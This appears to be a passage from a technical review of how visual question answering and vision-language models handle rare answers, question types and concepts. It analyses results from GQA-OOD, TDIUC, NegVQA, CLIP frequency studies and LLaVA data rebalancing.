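| System | Tail accuracy (%) | Head accuracy (%) | Head–tail gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 42.1 | 49.1 | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| BUTD with LM | 32.2 | 35.9 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| BUTD with BP | 30.8 | 34.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| BUTD with RUBi, question branch kept for testing | 42.1 | 49.4 | 7.3 | 17.3 |

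All three methods narrowed the gap, but only because accuracy fell further on common answers than on rare ones. LM lost 13.2 points on common answers and 9.9 on rare ones, which reduced the gap by 3.3 points. A smaller gap is an improvement for rare answers only if accuracy on them has also risen.

The last row helps to explain the losses. Keeping RUBi's question branch during testing restored tail accuracy to the level of plain BUTD, so the information in that branch was useful for rare answers as well as common ones. One reason is probably that a question narrows the choice to plausible answers. In the rose example, the statistics favour "red", but they also make "pink" far more likely than "wooden" or "left", so removing them makes it harder to rule out implausible answers.

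The training itself may also have weakened the main network. When the extra branch or the statistics already predict "red" for a red rose, the combined answer is nearly right, so the main network receives little correction. It then learns less from the most common examples, which could have taught it to recognise roses and tell colours apart. Once the branch is removed, the network no longer has the statistics and still lacks some of what it could have learned from those examples.

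The curves for different values of α support this explanation. The methods lowered accuracy over the full range of questions but left it almost unchanged for the rarest answers. At α = 1.2, the tail includes many moderately rare answers like "pink", which question statistics can help a model predict. These answers probably account for much of the loss. The statistics were little help with the rarest answers, so removing them made little difference.

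LM scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, the best result in the comparison. VQA-CP is deliberately built with different answer distributions for training and testing. LM scored 32.2% on the tail of GQA-OOD, so a method that does well under such a constructed change may not do well on answers that are naturally rare.

### Can the benchmark tell reasoning from guessing?

Kervadec and colleagues also tried to label individual answers by how the model had reached them. When the correct answer is rare, they label the model's answer "reasoned" if it is correct and "biased" if it is a common answer instead. They label all other cases "unknown". For these labels they used a stricter tail, with α below 0.7, and treated answers between 0.7 and 1.2 as borderline. In the rose example, pink becomes borderline, while white, yellow and blue remain rare.

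The "reasoned" label adds little information beyond tail accuracy. A correct prediction matches the reference answer, so if the reference answer is rare, the prediction is rare too. The rule therefore marks every correct answer to a tail question as reasoned, however the model produced it.

The blind baselines, which received no images, show why this is a problem. They got 17.8% and 24.0% of the tail questions right at α = 1.2. Unless all these correct answers were borderline, the rule would count some of them as reasoning about an image. Blind systems can get tail questions right because an answer that is rare in a narrow group, such as colours of violets, may be common among colour questions in general.

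Rare answers can also be right by luck. LXMERT gave tail answers to 18.7% of the validation questions. These answers were correct for 11.6% of all validation questions, and the rule labels those cases as reasoned. But more than a third of the tail answers were wrong, so LXMERT did not give them only when the image clearly supported them.

The type of question affects the labels too. LXMERT appeared to reason mostly on questions that ask it to verify a statement, choose between two options or combine two conditions. These have two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time, and a correct guess would earn the "reasoned" label whenever the correct answer was rare. Open questions have many more possible wrong answers, and LXMERT's answers to them received the "biased" label more often. This pattern may reflect a real difference in how the model handles the questions, but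 the number of possible answers could explain much of it.

The "biased" label has the opposite weakness because it covers two kinds of error. When four models answer "bike" or "bicycle" instead of "bridge", they may be following the usual answer, or they may have mistaken something in the picture for a bicycle. A model may even reason well, combining uncertain visual evidence with knowledge of what is common, and still be wrong about the unusual case.

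Kervadec and colleagues acknowledged in their transfer study that they had no formal proof that the oracle reasoned, because they lacked independent evidence of how a model reasons. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) goes further and argues that models often pass out-of-distribution tests through shortcuts that bypass visual grounding, the use of the relevant part of the image. Correct answers to rare questions are useful evidence of a model's accuracy but much weaker evidence of how it reached them.

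Changing the image is a more direct test. In *Enhanced Reasoning via Multimodal LLMs and Collaborative Inference*, Wen, Tan and colleagues (2025) paired each question with a randomly chosen other image, and each image with another question. If the model's answer stayed the same in either case, they classed the prediction as biased. This at least checks whether the answer depends on both inputs. However, the correct answer may be the same for the replacement image, especially for yes-or-no questions.

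### Results since 2021

Newer bias-reduction methods have not reliably improved accuracy on GQA-OOD. Wen and colleagues found that methods applied during training scored about the same as plain BUTD or lower, even though their developers could use GQA-OOD's validation questions to select the best version. Other methods adjust the model during testing, without access to the correct answers. Unlike the three earlier methods, these raised accuracy on test questions with rare answers (the tail), but they lowered it on those with common answers (the head) and scored about the same as BUTD overall.

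They also tested BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two families of vision-language models from 2023, without training them on GQA. The models' accuracy was comparable to that of BUTD, which had been trained on almost a million GQA questions. This may be partly because GQA accepts only one answer per question, so a model that hasn't learned the dataset's vocabulary can lose points for a reasonable alternative.

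Wen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of model. BUTD answers first, and the system accepts the answer if it passes the changed-input test and BUTD's confidence is high enough. Otherwise, a vision-language model receives BUTD's five most likely answers and a caption of the relevant part of the picture, and chooses one of the five. This method raised BLIP-2's score by about 11 points on the GQA-OOD validation questions and 9 on the test questions.

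The system works because BUTD often ranks the correct answer just below its first choice. In one out-of-distribution test, its first choice was correct in 41% of cases, and its top five included the correct answer in more than 80%. Questions with two possible answers make the second figure easier to reach, but the difference still suggests that many errors come from choosing between plausible answers. Adding only the captions raised the accuracy of one version of BLIP-2 by about 7 points on the validation questions. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that converting images into input for a language model can lose information.

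These results describe models that are now several generations old. Lu, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation* that developers still evaluate recent vision-language models mostly on early datasets such as VQA v2 and GQA, despite those datasets' extreme biases. *OODBench* (2026) tests later models on out-of-distribution data. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on the benchmark's ordinary questions and 58.9% on the harder of its two out-of-distribution sets. But OODBench is a different test from GQA-OOD, so its scores cannot show whether the accuracy gap between common and rare answers has grown or shrunk since LXMERT.

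*BayesVQA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new bias-reduction method on VQA-CP and on VQA-CE, which separates out questions where simple rules learned from the training data give the wrong answer. The method reached 61.53% overall accuracy on VQA-CE, up from 58.05% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The whole improvement came from the easy questions, where accuracy rose from 68.21% to 74.22%. On the questions where the simple rules fail, accuracy fell from 35.01% to 33.12%.

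## Rare question types and scoring by type

Question types are distributed as unevenly as objects and answers. Every question in Visual Genome begins with one of six question words, and nearly half begin with "what". Song and colleagues found a similar imbalance in how questions are asked in LLaVA 1.5's instruction-tuning data.

Some question types also have much more varied answers than others. The table shows how many Visual Genome questions have a correct answer that is among the dataset's most frequent answers.

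| Question word | Covered by the top 100 answers (%) | Covered by the top 1,000 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| When | 71.4 | 83.4 |
| What | 42.0 | 67.2 |
| Who | 35.5 | 60.5 |
| Where | 9.6 | 41.8 |
| Why | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| All questions | 41.1 | 64.1 |

A classifier limited to those 1,000 answers could get at most 18.7% of the "why" questions right. Many "how" questions ask "how many", so a few numbers can answer them. Answers to "why" questions are usually phrases that people word in many ways, so some of the low coverage comes from varied wording rather than unusual reasons.

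### The TDIUC dataset and its averages

Kafle and Kanan (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* that rare question types have little effect on overall accuracy. In the photographic part of the original VQA dataset, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "is" or "are" raises overall accuracy by more than 5%, while answering every "why" and "where" question correctly raises it by only 4.1%.

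The Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC) is a dataset designed to score each question type separately. It has 1,654,167 questions of 12 types about 167,437 images. Programs generated about 78% of the questions from existing image labels, and most of the rest came from the original VQA dataset and Visual Genome. One type consists of "absurd" questions about things not in the picture, for which the correct answer is "does not apply".

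Kafle and Kanan calculate the accuracy a for each of the T types and combine the results in two ways:

arithmetic mean-per-type accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) ÷ T

harmonic mean-per-type accuracy = T ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_T)

Suppose a test has two question types. One makes up 90% of the test, and a model gets 90% of those questions right. The other makes up the remaining 10%, and the model gets 10% of those right.

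- Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82%.
- The arithmetic mean is (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50%.
- The harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) = 18%.

If the model doubles its accuracy on the rare type to 20%, overall accuracy rises by one point to 83%, the arithmetic mean rises to 55%, and the harmonic mean rises to about 33%. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the weakest types, and it is zero if a model gets every question of any one type wrong.

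Common answers can still inflate the score within a type. A system that always answers "two" gets 36.19% of the counting questions in TDIUC's test set right. The normalised versions of the metrics therefore calculate accuracy separately for each answer, then average those accuracies within the type. Counting has 16 different answers, so the same system scores 100% on one and 0% on the other fifteen, for a normalised score of 6.25%.

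The next table shows the results of MCB-A, a system that weights parts of the image according to the question. An earlier version, trained on other data, won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

| Question type | Questions in TDIUC | Different answers | Accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 | 2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Absurd | 366,654 | 1 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Colour | 195,564 | 16 | 68.5 | 49.4 |
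| Counting | 164,762 | 16 | 51.0 | 20.8 |
| Kind of object | 93,555 | 385 | 85.5 | 23.2 |
| Scene | 66,706 | 83 | 93.1 | 38.5 |
| Position | 38,326 | 1,300 | 35.4 | 10.8 |
| Sport | 31,644 | 12 | 92.8 | 75.4 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 | 625 | 56.7 | 15.1 |
| Activity | 8,530 | 13 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Sentiment | 2,095 | 54 | 66.3 | 20.4 |
| Use of an object | 521 | 187 | 35.1 | 26.2 |

Much of the score on some seemingly easy question types comes from common answers. Questions about the kind of object, such as "What kind of furniture is in the picture?", have 385 different answers, but 25 of those answers cover more than 80% of the questions. MCB-A's accuracy on this type falls from 85.5% to 23.2% after normalisation.

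The choice of average can also change which model comes first. A plain four-layer network scored 81.1% overall, while MCB, which is MCB-A without attention, scored 79.2%. But the plain network's arithmetic mean across question types was 60.9%, compared with 65.8% for MCB, because it did best on the types with the most questions.

Giving every type equal weight makes the averages sensitive to types with few questions. The type about the use of objects has roughly 160 test questions, so a score of 35% has a sampling error of about 7 points either way. This error alone can move the arithmetic mean by 0.6 points. RAU, another system in the comparison, trails MCB-A by only 0.1 points on that mean, so their order could easily be due to chance.

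### A model trained only on rarer answers

Kafle and Kanan then tested whether questions with rare answers are harder or whether models are merely biased towards common answers. They collected the questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times in TDIUC into a subset called TDIUC-Tail, with 46,590 training questions and 22,065 test questions. They trained one MCB model on all of TDIUC and another on TDIUC-Tail, then tested both on the TDIUC-Tail test questions.

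| Question type | Trained on all of TDIUC (%) | Trained on TDIUC-Tail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| Counting | 4.9 | 29.8 |
| Activity | 51.8 | 74.4 |
| Sport | 71.6 | 93.7 |
| Kind of object | 63.9 | 75.9 |
| Position | 25.2 | 29.6 |
| Use of an object | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| All questions | 38.6 | 50.1 |

The version trained on everything was trained on the same rare examples and many others, yet it did worse on every type. A lack of examples therefore cannot explain its 6.8% score on rare colours. Kafle and Kanan conclude that MCB can learn rare answers but favours common ones because that raises its overall accuracy.

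However, the version trained on the subset also had an easier task, because TDIUC has only 16 colour answers and this version didn't have to choose between the rare ones and the common ones. Nor was "does not apply" an option, though it was the answer to more than a fifth of the full training questions. In ordinary use, a model has no advance information that the answer will be rare. The experiment shows that the image features were good enough to tell rare colours apart from each other, but it doesn't show that a model could do this while also recognising the common colours.

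Another of their results avoids this problem, because the possible answers stayed the same. They tested MCB-A on TDIUC's object-presence questions, using the version that won the 2016 challenge, which was trained on the original VQA dataset and Visual Genome. It correctly answered 86.3% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 11.2% of those whose answer was "no". In the original VQA dataset, 79% of questions beginning with "Is there a" have the answer "yes". After training on TDIUC, where the two answers are equally common, MCB-A scored 95.0% on the "yes" questions and 92.3% on the "no" questions, so the "no" questions were evidently not too hard for it.

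Bias explains much less of the low accuracy on questions about position and the use of objects. Removing the common answers raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on position and 0.9 points on use. These questions may be difficult, or they may have too few examples for each answer. Position questions have 1,300 different answers, and only 521 questions in the dataset are about the use of an object.

### Questions with "and", "or" and "not"

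Pretraining does not necessarily help a model answer an unfamiliar type of question. Jensen and Plank trained BAN from scratch on VQA v2 and fine-tuned the pretrained LXMERT on the same data. They tested both, without further training, on reworded questions and on two sets of questions with logical operators. VQA-Compose joins or negates existing questions, such as "Are trees visible?" and "Are the streetlamps on?". VQA-Supplement adds statements about objects or captions.

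| Test | BAN (%) | LXMERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| Reworded questions | 61.4 | 68.6 |
| VQA-Compose, at most one operator | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| VQA-Compose, several operators | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| VQA-Supplement, at most one operator | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| VQA-Supplement, several operators | 51.6 | 43.4 |

LXMERT's small lead on the simpler questions comes from the original questions, which have no operator. On the four VQA-Compose forms with exactly one operator, BAN scores higher, averaging 43.7% to LXMERT's 41.4%.

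However, BAN's advantage is weak evidence that it handles logic better. BAN scored 51.6% overall on VQA-Compose and LXMERT scored 49.5%, while always giving the same answer would score 50%. Jensen and Plank found that both models answered "no" too often, LXMERT more so. This bias lowers accuracy most on "or" questions, because their answer is usually "yes". When two questions were joined by "or", LXMERT scored 36.0%, less than the 41.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

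Adding a single "not" to questions also sharply reduced both models' accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% on one set of questions to 24.2% on their negations, and BAN's from 83.3% to 23.2%. Scores so far below 50% suggest that the models often answered as if the "not" were missing. The unnatural wording of some generated questions, such as "Are not trees visible?", may have contributed.

### Negation and logic in later models

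In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used a language model to negate 7,379 questions from existing datasets, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?". Each question had two answer options. The 20 vision-language models they tested, mostly from 2023 and 2024, scored an average of 29.7 points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions.

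Zhang and colleagues note that only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not", which they give as a possible cause of the loss. The size of the loss depends on what else the question requires. Molmo-72B lost only 2.8 points on questions about reading text in images (96.7% to 93.9%) but 13.5 points on reasoning questions (78.2% to 64.7%). It could therefore handle the unusual form well when the rest of the task was easy.

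*Hob-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026) tested newer models on 6,000 yes-or-no questions that each combine ten statements about a picture. Eight model configurations with little or no written reasoning, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, about the same as guessing. These are mostly small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

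Wang and colleagues also ran one model, GLM-4.6V-FlashX, in thinking mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering. Its accuracy on questions written in logical symbols rose from 48.6% to 63.5%. The gain depended on the minimum number of facts needed to answer the question. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 82.6% when three or four facts were enough, but only from 51.4% to 51.6% when seven or more were needed. All these questions are equally unusual in form, so the difference in gains suggests an effect of difficulty, although the groups also contain different kinds of logical expression.

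### Are the weak types rare or hard?

In TDIUC, accuracy tends to be higher on question types with more questions, but the rank correlation between the number of questions and MCB-A's accuracy is only about 0.55, which could be due to chance with 12 types. TDIUC has five times as many counting questions as sport questions, yet MCB-A is 42 points less accurate on counting. Results by question type on GQA-OOD are also hard to interpret, because some types have only two possible answers.

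Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, compared training data with accuracy more directly. They argue that people leave obvious information out of captions. For example, someone may write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. They searched the training data for words such as "left of", "before" and "not", and checked samples by hand to estimate how often the words described something visible. The table shows their estimates for Molmo, an open model from 2024, and the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter version. The last column rescales that accuracy so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

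| Type | Share of training data (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy by guessing (%) | Progress beyond guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 16.8 | 83.8 | 11.1 | 82 |
| Negation | 3.2 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 22 |
| Spatial relations | 2.2 | 87.6 | 25.0 | 83 |
| Before and after | 0.3 | 80.5 | 50.0 | 61 |

Accuracy is lowest on negation questions, although spatial relations are rarer in the training text. That estimate of rarity leaves out the object coordinates Molmo also learned from. The four tests also differ in difficulty. For example, the negation test requires the model to check four attributes and pick the one the object lacks.

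Experiments that keep the question type fixed provide clearer evidence of difficulty. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models had to count the blocks of each colour in a three-dimensional structure and get every count right. The best model succeeded in 7.2% of cases and people in 93.3%. When the same blocks appeared as flat, separately visible tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Both versions required counting by colour, so the frequency of that question type in the training data cannot explain the gain, which came mostly from the change in how the blocks were arranged.

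The effects of rarity and difficulty are harder to separate for large numbers. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that relative error generally grows with the number of objects in a picture, up to 50. But Kamath and colleagues observe that captions mostly count small groups and describe larger ones as "several" or "a group of", so high counts are also rarer in training. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) finds that counting is even harder when a picture contains several types of object.

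Extra training can improve accuracy on a weak question type, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the weakness. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on two sets of about 26,000 examples. The model scored 50.7% on counting when counting data made up 6.9% of the set and 54.4% when it made up 39%, a difference of about 19 of the 507 test questions. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025), Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues improved counting accuracy by up to 21% by training only a model's output layer, so at least some of the errors did not come from a failure to detect the objects.

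Negation may be a better candidate for a question type that models do poorly on because it is rare in their training data, since people find it easy. Kamath and colleagues found a meaningful negation in 2 of 100 captions written under instructions like those used for COCO, and in 52 of 100 when the instructions asked for it. They did not train a model on such captions, so they did not measure how much the extra examples would help.

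## How frequency in the training data predicts accuracy

GQA-OOD and TDIUC define rarity by counting questions in one VQA dataset. But a vision-language model learns about most objects from web captions and the conversations in its instruction tuning. Several studies have counted how often things occur in that material and compared the counts with accuracy.

Most of this work starts from CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match images with captions. Training makes the features of an image more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the same batch. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with one sentence for each possible class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and picks the closest match. LLaVA and many other vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so they may inherit its weaknesses.

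### Counting concepts in captions and images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from captions. They counted each concept in five sets of captioned images, the largest with 400 million pairs, in three ways:

- For captions, a program reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and records which captions contain it. If a concept has several words, it counts the captions that contain all of them.
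- For images, an automatic tagger called RAM++ marks which of the concepts each picture shows.
- The matched count includes only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture contain the concept.

A caption search for the night snake, a species, also finds captions about a snake crossing a road at night. The image tagger was itself trained on existing images, so it is probably least reliable for the rarest concepts. Counting a concept only when it is found in both the caption and the picture removes some of these errors. This matters because the caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5.3% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36.5% of those in YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs.

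A concept can also have several names, and a search for "sofa" misses captions that say "couch". Parashar and colleagues therefore counted synonyms too in *The Neglected Tails* (2024), though only in captions. When they tested CLIP, they found that replacing rare class names with more common synonyms improved its accuracy. The photographs were the same, so some of the errors on rare classes must have come from the name rather than the object's appearance.

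### Equal gains need multiplied data

Udandarao and colleagues compared the matched counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which they tested on classification and on retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse). The other 24 generate images from text. None of the tests was VQA. In all three tasks, average performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. For classification, this means:

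accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

The slope b is the number of points gained each time the frequency grows tenfold. Suppose that b is 10 and that a concept with 100 training examples has an accuracy of 30%:

| Training examples of the concept | Accuracy (%) | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | – |
| 1,000 | 40 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 90,000 |

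Each gain of 10 points requires ten times as many extra examples as the one before. On the same line, another 100 examples would add 3 points for the rarest concept in the table but only about 0.004 points for the most common one. New data therefore helps most when it covers rare concepts, but a random sample of the web contains very few examples of them. More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

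Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the log-linear relation arises because training sets contain more near-copies of the test images for common concepts. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but the relation remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on 30 million artificial images and captions, where the mix of concepts differs from that of the web.

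The Let It Wag! test covers the 290 concepts that were least frequent across the training sets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, even though ImageNet has more classes to choose between (1,000). Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the rare concepts may also be harder to tell apart. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. The gap appeared to be closing for the larger models, where accuracy on Let It Wag! rose by about 1.6 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

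### How closely single concepts follow the line

The straight lines describe groups of concepts, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged the results of concepts with similar frequencies. They left out groups that contained very few concepts. Averaging hides how much concepts of the same frequency differ in accuracy, so a single concept's accuracy may be hard to predict even when the lines fit well. The lines also dipped slightly for some of the most frequent concepts.

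Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, ranked individual ImageNet classes by frequency and by accuracy and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They agreed less for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images, and agreement weakened further as the training data grew. How often CLIP predicted a class was only weakly related to how common the class was.

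CLIP's predictions are less biased towards common classes than an ordinary classifier's, and Wen and colleagues attribute part of this to how CLIP trains. An ordinary classifier compares all 1,000 classes at every step, so the common classes are always among the alternatives to a rare one. CLIP compares only the captions in the current batch. In one of their datasets, a batch of 1,024 image-caption pairs covered about 600 of the classes, and a batch of web data covers a much smaller share of the concepts in the full dataset. Many common classes are therefore absent when a rare one appears, and they cannot bias that prediction. To test this explanation, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers with a random subset of the classes at each step. This made the classifiers' predictions much less biased towards common classes, and subsets of around 100 worked well.

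More descriptive captions and a wider range of concepts also made CLIP's accuracy depend less on concept frequency. The log-linear line describes how accuracy differs between common and rare concepts within one training set, so it cannot by itself predict how accuracy on rare concepts will change when the whole set grows or improves.

### Unusual pairs of familiar things

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected images whose combinations of objects never occurred in CLIP's training data. They could predict CLIP's performance on these images from how often the individual objects had occurred in that data, so new combinations of common objects are easier for CLIP than new combinations of rare ones.

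Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether the combination matters as well, once the frequency of its parts is taken into account. They measured this with PMI:

PMI(A, B) = log [p(A, B) ÷ (p(A) × p(B))]

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(A, B) is the share that contain both. In the earlier example of the zebra in the city, the ratio is 0.000005 ÷ (0.001 × 0.05), or 0.1, which gives the PMI of −2.3. A pair that occurs ten times as often as it would by chance has a PMI of about +2.3.

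Qu and Xie report far lower values, from about −16 to −24, because their formulas divide the counts by the number of different words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. For 400 million captions and natural logarithms, this lowers every PMI by about 19, so a reported value of −19 means the two words appear together about as often as they would by chance. Because the shift is the same for every pair, it does not affect the correlations.

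Researchers took 21,718 words that each occur in more than 10,000 LAION-400M captions. For 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another word, a language model wrote a caption and an image generator drew the scene. CLIP then tried to name the ImageNet class in each image. The researchers compared its accuracy with each pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together in captions than their separate frequencies would predict. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97.

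The image generator may draw unusual scenes badly, which would make them harder to recognise. A second experiment avoids most of this problem by using real ImageNet photographs. Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object onto each photograph, choosing objects with a range of PMI values for every class. The accuracy gap in this experiment was 10 points. Differences in difficulty between classes are unlikely to explain it, because every class was paired with both usual and unusual objects. Part of the gap may arise because the usual objects help identify the main one, as a saddle suggests that the animal next to it is a horse.

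Training CLIP further on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but barely changed it on the generated scenes. Qu and Xie call this training a promising strategy in the abstract of another version of the paper, *Worse Together*, but the result on the generated scenes suggests that CLIP had mainly learned to handle pasted pictures.

### What PMI predicts in visual question answering

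Qu and Xie then tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with OpenAI's CLIP encoder and one with an encoder trained on LAION-400M. They took the content words from each question and its correct answer, calculated the PMI of every pair of words, and averaged the results. For "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman". The accuracy gap is again the difference in accuracy between the questions in the top and bottom 5% by average PMI. TextVQA contains questions about writing in images.

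| Questions | LAION encoder: gap (points) | LAION encoder: correlation | OpenAI encoder: gap (points) | OpenAI encoder: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2, open | 15 | 0.62 | 13 | 0.73 |
| TextVQA | 15 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.76 |
| VQA v2, yes or no | 4 | 0.80 | – | – |

Qu and Xie do not say whether they calculated the correlations over single questions or over averages for groups of questions, but they must have used groups, because the accuracy gaps are too small to produce such high correlations over single questions. A single answer is usually either right or wrong, so scores vary greatly from one question to the next whatever the PMI. If accuracy rises steadily with PMI and the PMI values follow a bell curve, a 15-point gap between the extremes corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08 over single questions. A 4-point gap on yes-or-no questions corresponds to about 0.03, far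 below 0.80.

PMI is therefore useful for sorting many questions into easier and harder groups, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the model will get a particular question right. The gaps are also measured between two extremes that together make up a tenth of the questions. The difference between the more common half of the questions and the rarer half would be smaller.

The small gap on yes-or-no questions is partly expected, because guessing is right about half the time. Qu and Xie also found that LLaVA said "yes" more often when the words in the question commonly occur together, and they interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of the image. But the correlation they report (0.77) covers only questions whose correct answer is "yes", so better recognition of familiar pairs could also produce it. Lower accuracy on "no" questions when the words commonly occur together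 would suggest a bias towards "yes".

They attribute the gaps to CLIP, whose training data they counted. This attribution is less certain for VQA than for classification, because the PMI includes the answer. Questions with unusual answers tend to have a low PMI, and a language model biased toward common answers would get them wrong even with perfect vision. This language prior could therefore cause some of the gap.

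Larger vision encoders reduced the gap only slightly. Qu and Xie trained LLaVA-1.5 with four encoders of different sizes, all pretrained on LAION-400M:

| Questions | Gap with the smallest encoder (points) | Gap with the largest encoder (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2, open | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| TextVQA | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| VQA v2, yes or no | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The two encoders in between did not follow a consistent order. The experiment increased only the encoder's size and kept the captions and the 7-billion-parameter language model the same, so it did not test the effect of more data or a stronger language model. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and the gaps may be different in current models.

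### Rare entities in instruction tuning

After training on captions, the next stage is instruction tuning. Song and colleagues counted the four kinds of entity mentioned earlier (nouns, objects, pairs of objects and ways of asking) in LLaVA 1.5's 665,000 instruction-tuning examples. They used a grammar program to extract the nouns from the text and a language model to extract the ways of asking. For objects, they used a language model to propose candidates from the text and then an object detector to look for them in the picture.

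They then built a reverse index, which lists the training examples for each entity. The number of examples listed for an entity is its frequency. The index also shows which examples to remove or copy to change that frequency.

Song and colleagues argue that rare entities account for most of LLaVA 1.5's failures. They ran the model on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, and on MME, a broader test, and added up the failures from the most common entity to the rarest. A cumulative count cannot show an error rate. If 700 of 1,000 questions were about rare objects, and the model got 10% of questions wrong for both rare and common objects, 70 of its 100 errors would concern rare objects even though rarity had no effect on accuracy.

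Song and colleagues' own figures also suggest the opposite. They ranked the failures from common to rare, and the frequency range of the rarer half covered, on average, 99.68% of all entities and 68.65% of the training examples. The other half of the failures must therefore involve the most common 0.32% of entities. Those entities belong to the head by the cut-offs they use elsewhere, which place the top 2% of objects and the top 1.3% of nouns in the head.

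A comparison in their appendix gives better support, because it includes correct answers as well as failures. They ranked entities from most to least common, so a higher number means a rarer entity:

| Entities | MME: average rank when correct | MME: average rank when wrong | POPE: average rank when correct | POPE: average rank when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1,035 | 1,068 | 313 | 340 |
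| Objects | 842 | 1,035 | 319 | 336 |
| Pairs of objects | 71,123 | 79,104 | 27,457 | 30,989 |

Wrong answers involved rarer entities in all six comparisons, but most of the differences were small. The largest was for objects in MME, where the average rank was 23% higher (meaning rarer) for wrong answers. Song and colleagues give no measure of chance variation.

### Rebalancing the examples

To reduce the imbalance, Song and colleagues first removed examples that contain only common entities. Each entity gets a probability of selection:

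probability = cut-off ÷ number of training examples that contain the entity

The cut-off for nouns is 120, so a noun that occurs in 120 or fewer examples is always selected, and one that occurs in 1,200 has a 10% chance. A program randomly selects entities in each example according to their chances and keeps the example if enough of the four kinds of entity have at least one selected. This left 581,000 examples.

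They then added artificial examples of rare entities to bring the number of examples back to the original. An image generator redrew pictures of these entities in a different style, a captioning model described the new pictures, and a language model turned the descriptions into conversations. In some cases, the language model instead rewrote existing conversations using rarer synonyms.

After both steps, LLaVA 1.5 improved from 61.9% to 62.9% on GQA and from 76.6% to 76.9% on VQA v2. The average gain over 11 benchmarks was 2.28 points. More than a third of that came from SEED-Bench-2, for which the paper gives two starting scores, 48.7% and 57.2%. With the higher starting score, the gain on that benchmark is 0.2 points instead of 8.7, and the average gain falls to about 1.5.

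Song and colleagues also measured accuracy by rarity on questions with images from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Unlike the cumulative plot, these are real accuracies for common and rare groups:

| Questions | Original (%) | After removing examples (%) | After adding artificial examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest 5% | 67.9 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| Rarest 20% | 68.5 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
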